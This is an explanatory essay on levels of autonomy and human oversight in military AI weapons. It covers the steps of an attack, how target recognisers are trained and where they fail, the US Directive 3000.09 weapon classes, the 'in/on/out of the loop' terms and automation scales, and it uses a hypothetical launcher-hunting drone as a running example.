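# Levels of autonomy and human oversight in military AI, and the risk of corrupted data in systems that keep learning

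## How a weapon finds a target and how a model learns to recognise one

Military AI is software that does work armed forces used to leave to human judgement, such as reading surveillance images, planning routes and, in some weapons, finding and attacking targets. Autonomy is a machine's ability to do such tasks without human input. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, surveyed 381 military systems for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and found that every form of autonomy relies on the same three capabilities. The machine senses its surroundings, a program selects an action, and motors, wings or a warhead carry it out.

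*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that both Russia and Ukraine have fielded drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and steer themselves into what they attack, but that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that AI chose the final target, according to a New York Times story summarised in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found a small commercial AI computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, in the wreckage, with readable object-recognition code. The code is good evidence that the drone could recognise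 objects. It is harder to tell from the hardware whether a person had already picked out the petrol station, and the investigators belong to one side of the war.

So "the AI chose the target" is a claim about one particular step of an attack, and it helps to have the steps apart.

### A drone that hunts launchers

In a hypothetical case, an army wants to destroy its enemy's mobile rocket launchers and sends a drone. Each launcher is a truck with rocket tubes on its back. It uses the same roads as civilian trucks, and from the air it looks much like them when a tarpaulin covers the tubes.

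| Feature | The drone as it starts out |
| --- | --- |
| Sensor | A thermal camera, which forms an image from heat and works day and night |
| Recogniser | A neural network that computes, for each vehicle in view, a score between 0 and 1 for "launcher"; its training ended before the flight |
| Threshold | 0.8; a vehicle that scores at least this much sets off an alert |
| Radio link | Carries images and scores to a ground station and commands back to the drone; works throughout the flight |
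| Person responsible | One operator at the ground station, who sets the search area before launch and must approve each attack |
| Weapon | One small guided missile |

### The steps of an attack

The usual list of steps comes from the US Air Force. In 1996 its chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, predicted that within a few decades armed forces would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object on land or at sea. The phrase became an unofficial slogan and later gained "engage" and "assess", according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). In plainer words, the steps are find, identify, track, select, engage and assess.

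The drone finds a vehicle when its software picks out a warm, vehicle-sized patch on the road. It identifies the vehicle by computing the launcher score. Tracking means following the same vehicle from one image to the next, and if the vehicle disappears under a bridge, the drone may have to identify it again. Selection comes next. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines it as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Engagement is the use of force, when the missile leaves the drone and homes in on the target. Afterwards, the operator uses the camera to assess whether the missile hit and what it hit.

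Machines can perform each of these steps, at least in a narrow sense. The MQ-4C Triton, an unarmed American surveillance aircraft, can detect and classify targets, mark them for another weapon and help to assess the damage after a strike. Of the 154 systems in which Boulanin and Verbruggen found some autonomy in targeting, 50 used recognition software only to advise a person, who decided whether to attack. Another 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement, and most of those were defences against incoming projectiles, which arrive too fast for anyone to respond. The count is nine years old and the war in Ukraine has surely changed the numbers since, but machines could already perform the whole sequence then.

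Selection is the step where it is least clear whether a machine can do the job. A commander deciding whether to attack a truck has to judge whether it is a launcher, whether there are civilians beside it, whether the rules of engagement allow an attack there, and whether the weapon is the right one. The recogniser's score helps only with the first question. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found that existing systems could not detect whether civilians surrounded a target. If a machine selects the target, either people have settled the other questions beforehand or nobody has. According to Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, a Swedish drone that did so relied on a map that a person had drawn. Some of the human judgement was therefore made in advance, when the map was drawn.

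In the launcher hunt, the operator selects the targets. The Department of Defense lists the tasks that a weapon may still perform in such cases: acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and guiding the missile at the end of its flight. An operator who works this way chooses among the vehicles that the software has flagged and may never look at the others.

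### Autonomy and learning are different things

A weapon can select targets without any machine learning, though people often confuse target selection with learning, perhaps because both are called AI. The simplest example Boulanin and Verbruggen give is a landmine, which follows one fixed rule and detonates if the weight on it is between two values. The Israeli Harpy, a flying munition, is far more complex. It circles over a preset area, searches for signals from enemy radars and dives onto one of the radars. It can do this with nobody in control after launch, by following rules written beforehand.

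Most target recognition used to compare sensor data with a library of stored templates of known targets, a method that dates from the 1970s. A tank might match on its shape and height, and a submarine on its sound. The method did badly in bad weather or against cluttered backgrounds, and a fielded system could not add new targets to its own library.

A system can also learn without being a weapon. Without its missile, the launcher-hunting drone would still have a trained neural network but could not attack anything. An autonomous weapon, in turn, does not need to learn. The drone could keep its missile and work without an operator or a neural network, following the rule "fire at any vehicle longer than ten metres with a hot engine". That rule would also endanger long trucks on the road. The formal classes of weapon depend on who selects the target, whatever software the weapon uses.

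A model can learn to recognise a target from examples, so nobody has to write the rule. Collecting pictures of launchers under tarpaulins and lorries full of pipes is much easier than writing a rule in advance that tells them apart in rain and from any side.

### What training does

Those pictures are the training data. Each has a label, "launcher" or "truck", that a person or a record has attached to it as the right answer. The software reads a thermal image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. The network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called parameters, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers to produce a single score. A modern recogniser has millions of parameters. They can be random at the start of training, in which case the scores are useless.

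Training adjusts them. The training program runs an image through the network and compares the score *s* with the label by means of a penalty, or loss. A common choice is −ln(*s*) for a launcher and −ln(1 − *s*) for a truck. A launcher that scores 0.2 then costs 1.61, and one that scores 0.9 costs only 0.11. The program works out how the loss *L* would change if each parameter *w* rose slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

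*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. After many passes over many images, the scores mostly agree with the labels. This arithmetic does not check whether the labels are correct, so if someone has labelled a truck "launcher", the program adjusts the parameters to fit that mistake just as it would to fit a correct label. What the network has learned is spread over millions of numbers, so nobody can read a rule about rocket tubes directly from them.

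Developers then test the network on labelled images that they kept out of the training. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists the contents of one such collection, drawn from MSTAR, a public set of American radar images that researchers have used for more than 25 years. The collection has 3,112 training images and 2,778 test images of eleven objects, including two models of tank, a ZIL-131 truck and a D7 bulldozer. The list gives one serial number for each object. Each tank in the test is therefore the same vehicle as in the training images, seen from a radar angle two degrees different, which makes the test fairly easy.

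### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the drone raises an alert. Wherever they set it, the drone will sometimes raise an alert for a truck (a false match) and sometimes fail to raise one for a launcher (a miss). Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses.

Suppose 2,000 civilian trucks and 10 launchers pass under the camera in a week. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general.

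| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Trucks flagged | Share of alerts that are launchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 75% |

At the lower threshold, the recogniser detects 90% of launchers and wrongly flags only 1% of trucks, but more than two thirds of its alerts are trucks because trucks far outnumber launchers. The share of alerts that are launchers is *Nd* / (*Nd* + *Tf*), where *N* is the number of launchers, *T* the number of trucks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-match rate. With the same recogniser, threshold and number of launchers, this share falls as the number of trucks on the road rises.

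This is also why a single accuracy figure is not very informative. A recogniser that called every vehicle a truck would be right 99.5% of the time in this example but would never find a launcher. *YOLOatr* (2025) describes a recogniser for thermal images, the kind this drone uses, with up to 99.6% accuracy at distances of up to 5,000 metres, and acknowledges that it did not compare accuracy with the rate of false alarms. An operator who has to decide about a particular alert needs the false-alarm rate more than the accuracy figure.

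The right threshold depends on how bad it is to destroy a civilian truck compared with letting a launcher survive to fire, so it can't be chosen on technical grounds alone. Someone in the army has to make that judgement, and whoever sets the threshold at 0.8 is making it, whether or not they realise it.

Some trucks are also more likely than others to be falsely matched. A network in *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026) tended to label civilian trucks as military if they had dark cabs or towed long, green, missile-like loads. It also mislabelled a fire engine and a red-cabbed truck, possibly because some of its training pictures showed artillery and tanks firing with a bright red flame. The dataset was small, so these results are only suggestive. A thermal camera would not register the green or the red, but it could still pick up the long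 cylinder, so the driver with a load of pipes would face a higher risk than the average in the table.

### Training and use

Training and use are separate phases for this drone. Once it is in the air, its network's parameters stay fixed and the network only computes scores. The accuracy of those scores depends on how closely the road below resembles the training data. Some other systems keep learning after they are fielded, which creates additional problems.

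The resemblance can fail in ways that a test score doesn't show. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on the MSTAR radar images and got the usual 99% on the standard test. Shaya then trained and tested the network on the same images with the vehicle blacked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground. The network still named the right vehicle 73% of the time, against 10% for guessing. On a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle models, a network that scored 97% on scenes like those in its training scored only 23% on new ones. Cutting away the background raised that to 31%, so the background had been causing some of its errors. If the army photographed its launchers on a sandy test range and its trucks on motorways, the drone may have learned to identify launchers by the sand around them.

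Accuracy also falls as the viewing angle moves away from those in the training data. With the amount of training data held constant, Shaya found average accuracy of 57% when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, and 26% at 45 degrees. When the training data covered most vehicles at the test angle but lacked a few, the network misidentified nine in ten images of the missing vehicles, at the widest gap, as a vehicle it had been trained on at that angle. These results come from radar images and mostly a single type of network, so the numbers will not carry over to a thermal camera. But a system using one would probably fail in the same way, and could confidently label a truck a "launcher" if that kind of truck was missing from its training data.

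Buying a better off-the-shelf network does not solve this problem. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of ready-made detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage that none of them had trained on. For small objects filmed from the air, none reached 10% on a standard measure that rewards finding objects and placing a tight box around them. The measure is strict, and a box that left out a tank's gun barrel scored lower. But the detectors only had to separate vehicles from people, which is far easier than telling launchers from trucks, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data is still crucial. That helps to explain the demand for footage from real wars. The company Enabled Intelligence is set to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage from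 Ukraine, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026).

Shaya suggests one simple safeguard. The sensor's angle is always known, so software can compare it with the angles in the training data for each type of vehicle and send the image to a human analyst when the difference is large. The launcher-hunting drone could do the same with its camera angle, as long as its radio link works and someone has time to look at the image.

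## Semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons

The best-known classes of autonomous weapon come from Directive 3000.09, a US Department of Defense policy first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty to ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest, no other country had published so detailed a policy when the directive first appeared.

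The Department of Defense's 2023 glossary defines three classes of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon is one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon built to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has malfunctioned.

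The definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes supervised weapons, so they are a subclass of autonomous weapons rather than a midpoint between semi-autonomous and autonomous ones. The two classes differ in who selects the target. A supervised weapon selects its own target, and its operator can only stop the attack. If the operator is looking at another screen or can't decide, the attack goes ahead, whereas with a semi-autonomous weapon there would be no attack.

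The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the older version of the directive, defined selection as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged". That is clearer than the current word, "identification", because recognition software can identify vehicles without any decision to attack them, and a semi-autonomous weapon may do that too. The directive does not cover mines, although landmines work without a person selecting their victims.

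A person can select a target without doing much of the thinking. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, gives the example of fighter pilots. An F-16 pilot must combine readings from several sensors to judge whether an approaching aircraft is an enemy. The newer F-35 combines the readings itself and gives the pilot the result. A Dutch air force colonel told Saxon that he didn't know whether the result would be correct, but at least he wouldn't have to spend time working it out. Saxon concludes that it is artificial to call such an aircraft either semi-autonomous or autonomous. Under the directive it is still not autonomous, because the pilot decides whether to fire, but the pilot may contribute very little to the judgment behind that decision.

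### The launcher-hunting drone in each class

The launcher-hunting drone starts out semi-autonomous because its operator must approve each attack. The army can move it into another class by changing what happens after a vehicle scores 0.8, while keeping the same camera, network, threshold and missile.

| After a vehicle scores 0.8 | Who selects the target | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The drone raises an alert and fires only if the operator approves | The operator | Semi-autonomous |
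| The drone raises an alert and fires 20 seconds later unless the operator stops it | The drone | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| The drone fires at once and accepts no stop command | The drone | Autonomous, without supervision |

In the invented week described earlier, eight vehicles scored 0.8 or more, and two of them were civilian trucks. Suppose the army has sent enough drones to attack all eight. If the operator has to approve each attack, both trucks survive unless the operator wrongly approves one. If the operator has a veto, both survive only if the operator notices both errors within 20 seconds. Without a veto, the drones attack both trucks.

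The length of the countdown matters too. If the army cut it to half a second, the drone would still have a stop button, but no person could press it in time. It would be hard to call that drone operator-supervised, since the definition requires that the operator can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. The glossary does not give a minimum time, so somebody has to judge whether a countdown is long enough.

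### What counts as a specific target group

An operator may select a "specific target group" for a semi-autonomous weapon to attack, rather than selecting each target individually. The Department of Defense defines such a group as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla of ships. A type of target does not count, even a narrow one like a single model of tank. The 2012 directive used the phrase without defining it.

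Without this limit, the classes would no longer be distinct. The army could have its operator "select" all enemy launchers, send the drone out for the day and call it semi-autonomous. Under the 2023 definition, the operator may select "the three launchers that a satellite photographed in the quarry this morning", but not "any launcher within 40 kilometres", because the drone would then be choosing the targets.

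Once an operator has selected a specific group of targets, such as ten tanks, a semi-autonomous weapon may select which of them to hit. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, describes munitions that do this in two stages. A carrier flies to the group and releases several smaller guided munitions, and each of these selects its own target from the group without human involvement.

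The difficulty is that target groups can break up. Noah Tan describes a case in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 while a revision of the directive was pending. Aerial reconnaissance detects a particular formation of enemy tanks, which seems to be a specific target group, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. May the drones now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, if they stay inside the brigade's search area?

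Tan thinks this would arguably break the link to the original human judgement, and that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible if the drones then broke the laws of war. The directive does not settle the matter because it does not specify how tightly bound a group has to be.

A sensible answer depends on whether a person or system has kept track of the tanks. If a surveillance aircraft has followed each of them since the formation broke up, the operator's selection still applies to those tanks wherever they have gone. If the drones attack any tank they find, including one that has just arrived from another unit, they are selecting individual targets from a type, and the attack is autonomous. Keeping the drones inside a set area makes them less likely to attack the wrong tank, but it doesn't change whether the operator or the drones select the targets.

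A target selection quickly goes out of date. A tank that drives at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so if nobody has watched it, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After 10 minutes the circle would have been only 79 square kilometres, because the area grows with the square of the delay. The problem is worse in the launcher hunt, because three launchers that leave the quarry and join a main road are soon among hundreds of vehicles that look much like them, most with civilians inside.

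### A homing missile, an anti-radar drone and a ship's gun

A fire-and-forget missile steers itself after launch. Some of these missiles lock on to a target only in flight. They fly towards where the target should be, switch on their seeker (the sensor in the nose) and home in on what it detects. Generally, nobody can recall them. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official quoted in the New York Times, compares such missiles to an attack dog that police send after a suspect (Lipton, 2023). The technology dates back to at least 1945, when, according to CNAS, an autonomous, radar-guided glide bomb was first used in combat against ships.

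The Department of Defense counts this missile as semi-autonomous, even though it picks an object out of its seeker's view with no human help. The classification depends on the crew following procedures that maximize the chance that the selected target is the only one in the "acquisition basket" when the seeker switches on. The basket is the area in which the seeker can find something to home in on.

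The same missile can therefore be semi-autonomous in one use and not in another. It is semi-autonomous if a crew fires it at a lone warship on the open sea, but not if they fire it into a busy strait because a warship is probably there, since the missile then selects the ship. The definition is loose for cases between these extremes because it requires the best odds that the crew's procedures can achieve but sets no minimum.

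Better seekers will make this condition harder to meet. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) imagines a future air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to look for a target where radio does not work. A commander has authorised the use of force, an operator has launched the missile, and nobody can overrule it afterwards. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, argues that the same is true of today's radar-guided missiles and that the only difference is a smarter seeker. That difference seems to matter more than this argument allows. A crew has to send a simple seeker to nearly the right spot, so they need to know roughly where the target is. A seeker that could tell a bomber from an airliner by sight could search a much larger area, and a crew could launch it with no particular aircraft in mind.

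Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on what people know at launch. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a pilot who believes there is an enemy radar at a certain place and fires a missile at it. Some distance out, the missile switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, even if the radar is on the roof of a hospital. The Harpy, the circling anti-radar munition, could hit the hospital too. Nobody supervises either weapon after launch, and they do much the same thing in their last few seconds. But the missile is semi-autonomous because the pilot had a particular radar in mind, while the Harpy is autonomous because its crew chose only an area and a type of target.

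The Harpy's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, has disputed this description. On 29 June 2015 it told Saxon by email that there was always a "man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquired targets, and that no current system had the circling mode. Its promotional material, however, described the Harpy as loitering for many hours and attacking radars autonomously. The day after the email, Saxon found that the company's website still called the Harpy a "fire and forget" autonomous weapon. The email is hard to reconcile with the company's published descriptions, and most writers on the subject treat the Harpy as autonomous.

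The Harpy's successor, the Harop, is semi-autonomous because of one change. It has a person in the loop for selecting and engaging targets, as Scharre explained in a 2014 article for Just Security. He thought that armies would usually prefer this arrangement because it makes them less likely to hit their own side or waste an expensive munition. In CNAS (2014), he could name only one weapon in use, the Harpy, that searched a wide area and attacked by itself. Many loitering munitions still reportedly needed an operator to approve each strike, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022).

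The US Navy has used Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down missiles and aircraft close to a ship, since 1980. Horowitz explains that a person normally controls it directly, but if more threats arrive than a person can follow, the operator can switch on an automatic mode in which the gun selects its targets and fires. In that mode it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense counts a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous, though it exempts ship defences like this one from an extra round of senior approval.

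It is less clear how much control supervision gives the operator of Phalanx. The operator decides when to turn the automatic mode on and can turn it off, but has little chance to judge any particular shot, because a missile flying at the speed of sound covers two kilometres in about six seconds.

### In, on and out of the loop

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, defines another widely used set of terms. The "loop" is the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. A weapon has a human in the loop if it can select targets and use force only on a human command. It has a human on the loop if it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. It has a human out of the loop if it does both without any human input or interaction.

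The same two organisations matched these names to the Pentagon's terms in Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). They paired "in" with semi-autonomous, "on" with supervised and "out" with autonomous. The match is only rough, as the test cases show.

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Loop scheme of 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homing missile fired at a particular ship | Semi-autonomous | In the loop at launch; nobody can intervene afterwards |
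| Harop | Semi-autonomous | In the loop |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop by its wording, but Human Rights Watch calls it "automatic" |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Out of the loop |

Human Rights Watch argues that guns such as Phalanx should fall outside the proposed ban because they carry out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, which makes them easier to control than weapons that roam freely. The argument has some merit, since the sky around a warship under missile attack is much simpler than a road. But it depends on where the weapon operates, which the labels "in", "on" and "out of the loop" leave out because they describe only the person's role. The Harpy also follows preset rules, but the territory it searches is not structured.

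The word "autonomous" also has different meanings in the two schemes. The Pentagon applies it to every supervised weapon, however good the supervision. Human Rights Watch uses "fully autonomous" for weapons with nobody in the loop and for those whose supervisor can do so little that they are effectively unsupervised. The launcher-hunting drone would count as fully autonomous because of its half-second countdown. Under this definition, Human Rights Watch could write in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, even though Phalanx had been at sea for 32 years. Anyone who reads that a country has, or has banned, "autonomous weapons" needs to know which meaning the writer intended.

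More recently, Human Rights Watch has moved away from defining weapons by the human's place in the loop. Its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes autonomous weapons systems as ones that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human inputs. This definition is closer to the Pentagon's, and on a plain reading it would include Phalanx.

### The case against the word "loop"

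Horowitz would like people to stop talking about loops. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and he says his office left it out on purpose. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2021, however, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked in the Pentagon's office for countering drones, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong".

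Horowitz starts from ordinary weapons. "In the loop" suggests a person who watches an attack and can intervene until the end, but nobody has that kind of control over a homing missile in flight, let alone an unguided bomb. Much of what armies already use would fail a standard of continuous oversight. Scharre had made a similar point in another 2014 article for Just Security, arguing that some proposals for "meaningful human control" assumed far more control than people have over the homing munitions that every major military uses.

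Horowitz adds that the phrase "in the loop" does not distinguish a commander who approves a mission from an operator who approves a single shot. Somebody has always authorised the use of force and is responsible for it, so he would rather talk about that person's judgement.

Other writers count decisions made before a weapon is used as part of the loop. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue that people are never really out of the loop, because they decide when and where to deploy a weapon and what limits to build in. In *Autonomy of Weapon Systems*, Alwardt and Krüger (2016) rate a cruise missile as under total human control because people fix its actions in advance.

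Saxon replies to Schmitt and Thurnher that some weapons react too fast for any person to influence them, so operators and commanders are out of the loop in practice, whatever they decided beforehand. Human Rights Watch also objects to the Pentagon's preferred phrase, because the directive does not define an "appropriate level" of judgement or specify who decides what is appropriate. According to Tan in Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. That is a fair reason not to fix one level for every weapon, but the phrase can't rule out any particular weapon until somebody specifies the level required.

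Horowitz is right that the lack of oversight after launch does not separate autonomous weapons from ordinary ones. A gunner can't recall a shell, just as the Harpy's crew can't recall a Harpy. But the shell lands roughly where the gunner aimed it, and the gunner or a spotter can know what is there. The Harpy's crew can't know which radar it will hit or what will be next to it. A decision made before launch provides less oversight when the person making it knows less about the target, and describing oversight as "human judgement" can obscure this as easily as describing it in terms of loops. Suppose a commander sends the launcher-hunting drone, with no operator, over an empty military road for ten minutes, and the next day over a motorway for ten hours. An accountable person has authorised the use of force in both cases, but the second decision is far more reckless.

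### What a weapon can do and what its users permit

In some newer weapons, a setting determines whether a person or the weapon selects the target. The American company Anduril makes the Altius family of drones, some of which carry a warhead. Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones* quotes the company as saying that the drones are autonomous, that one operator can control several of them, and that they have demonstrated target recognition and "autonomous coordinated strike". But ASDNews' *ALTIUS-700M Hits All Targets in Successful Test* (2024) says that the operator of the larger armed version keeps decisive control.

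Tan tries to work out which class the Altius drone belongs to. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", which would make it a supervised autonomous weapon. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone finds a possible target, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort. If so, a drone that could carry out the whole attack is being run as a semi-autonomous weapon. All of this comes from the manufacturer, which has reasons to stress autonomy to some audiences and control to others. Roaten (2026) reports in *US Army to fire armed LRPF from BlackHawk for Project Convergence* that an American soldier operated an Altius-700M in a 2026 exercise, so the army's own rules for approving attacks now matter more than Anduril's claims.

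Altius is hard to classify under the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select and engage targets alone, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can act alone but is not permitted to fits both definitions. In practice, the Department of Defense classifies weapons by intended use and, for approval purposes, treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if none of its modes is intended for autonomous operation. Tan agrees that the choice to let a weapon act alone is part of what makes it autonomous.

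There is a good argument for classifying weapons by what they are permitted to do rather than what they could do. Almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent computer could be reprogrammed to pick its own targets, so a category based on ability would soon include nearly all of them and be of little use. It would also group the weapons of an army that insists on human approval with those of an army that doesn't.

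A weapon's permission to fire without human approval is much easier to change than its hardware. The three versions of the launcher-hunting drone might differ by only a few lines of code. If enemy jamming cut the radio link while a launcher was preparing to fire, the drone's users would have a strong reason to switch to a version that needs no approval to strike. American commanders are not allowed to make this change without the required authorization, but an outsider would find it hard to check whether they had. As in Zaporizhzhia, the wreckage alone might not be enough to tell, and investigators might need the software settings or the operator's testimony.

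## Scales that grade autonomy by function or by human role

The Pentagon's scheme assigns each weapon a single label, but in the launcher hunt that label describes only a small share of the choices. The drone starts out as semi-autonomous, yet the operator judged only eight of the 2,010 vehicles that passed under the drone's camera in the hypothetical week. The software dismissed the other 2,002, including four launchers, without anyone checking.

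Engineers who study automation have more detailed scales, and the best known is older than the debate about autonomous weapons.

### Ten levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles for jobs such as searching the seabed and recovering objects. It described ten ways to divide the work between a person and a computer. The table paraphrases the most familiar version of this scale, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

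| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
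| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and ignores the person |

The launcher-hunting drone is at level 5 if the operator must approve each attack, and at level 6 if the operator has 20 seconds to stop it. The version that accepts no stop command could be at any level from 7 to 10, depending on what it reports afterwards. A report comes too late to protect the driver of a truck the drone has hit, but an officer who sees a picture of the burning truck can ground the other drones.

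Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that the scale mostly covers decisions and actions. It does not cover how a machine collects and interprets information before anyone makes a decision.

### Four functions with separate grades

Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a machine's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. The split follows a simple model of how people handle information, from sensing to response. A designer grades each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic, so one machine can have four different grades. The drone starts out with the following grades.

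| Function | The drone's part | The human part | Automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Films the vehicles in the search area | The operator sets the area before launch | High |
| Analysing it | Scores every vehicle and flags those at 0.8 or more | The army sets the threshold beforehand | High |
| Deciding | Proposes an attack on a flagged vehicle | The operator approves or refuses | Medium |
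| Acting | Fires a missile that steers itself to the vehicle | None after approval | High |

The three versions of the drone differ only in their grade for deciding. Arguments about people in or on the loop are mostly about that grade. But in this example, every mistaken attack on a truck starts with an error in the analysis, when the network gives the truck a score of 0.8 or more.

Even four grades don't measure how good the analysis is or how the army has set it up. If the army lowers the threshold to 0.5, the operator has to refuse 20 trucks in the week instead of two, but all four grades stay the same.

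Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers choose which functions to automate, and how far. Their main test is how automation affects the people who work with it, since it changes their work rather than simply replacing it. An operator may lose track of the situation or trust the machine too much. They then ask designers to consider how reliable the machine is and how serious its errors would be. By these tests, because a missile strike is irreversible, an army could reasonably automate the filming and scoring of vehicles but leave the decision to strike to a person.

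Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match what happens in real life. This is a serious problem for a designer who wants to know how well an operator will perform, but it matters less to someone who only wants to record which jobs the machine does. Even then, a "medium" grade for deciding means only that the operator is supposed to decide, and the grade would be the same if the operator approved everything without looking.

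### Five levels of human control

The roboticist Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) adapted research on how people supervise machines into five levels of human control and judged each one.

| Level | Who does what | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
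| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Could be acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program picks a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program picks a target and a person has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program picks a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

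These verdicts are based on the psychology of fast and slow thinking. When people judge quickly, they tend to settle on one interpretation, ignore missing evidence and accept what a computer suggests. They may see men loading muckrakes onto a truck and mistake the rakes for rifles. Slower deliberation can correct such mistakes, but it takes time and attention, and stress easily disrupts it.

The most surprising verdict is the one against having an operator approve a target the program proposes, because the launcher-hunting drone works this way in its most restricted version. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the operator selects the target by approving it, whereas Sharkey describes the program as selecting it.

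Approving a target is a different task from choosing one, even when the network and its scores are the same. Suppose one screen shows all eight flagged vehicles together and lets the operator pick which to attack, while another shows them one at a time, each with an "approve" button. An operator choosing from the full set has to compare the vehicles and find a reason for each pick, and two lorries carrying pipes may stand out among six launchers. An operator shown one vehicle at a time only has to say yes or no, and can say yes just because the computer suggested it. Sharkey cites an experiment on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who approved single proposals were significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong.

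A list by itself is a weak safeguard, though. Sharkey warns that if the program ranks the vehicles, the operator may just take the top one. A list without a "none of these" option could be worse than a single proposal, because the operator has to choose a vehicle to attack without being asked whether to attack at all. Neither screen shows the four launchers that the network missed.

Rejecting every system in which a person approves single proposals seems too broad. An operator with ten minutes, a clear picture and no other work could think very carefully about one truck proposed as a target, while an operator with 30 seconds for a list of eight could not. The argument depends on time and attention, which the level numbers don't measure. The ideal level is also very demanding, because it requires full awareness of the target area at the time of the attack and a way to call the attack off quickly.

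Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose applying a slightly modified version of the five levels more flexibly, through "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it performs its tasks, and the "then" part sets the kind of human control the law would require. For example, the rules might require only that a person be able to veto an attack by a gun that defends a warship against missiles, but require a person to deliberate before a drone attacks anything on a public road.

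### China's five criteria

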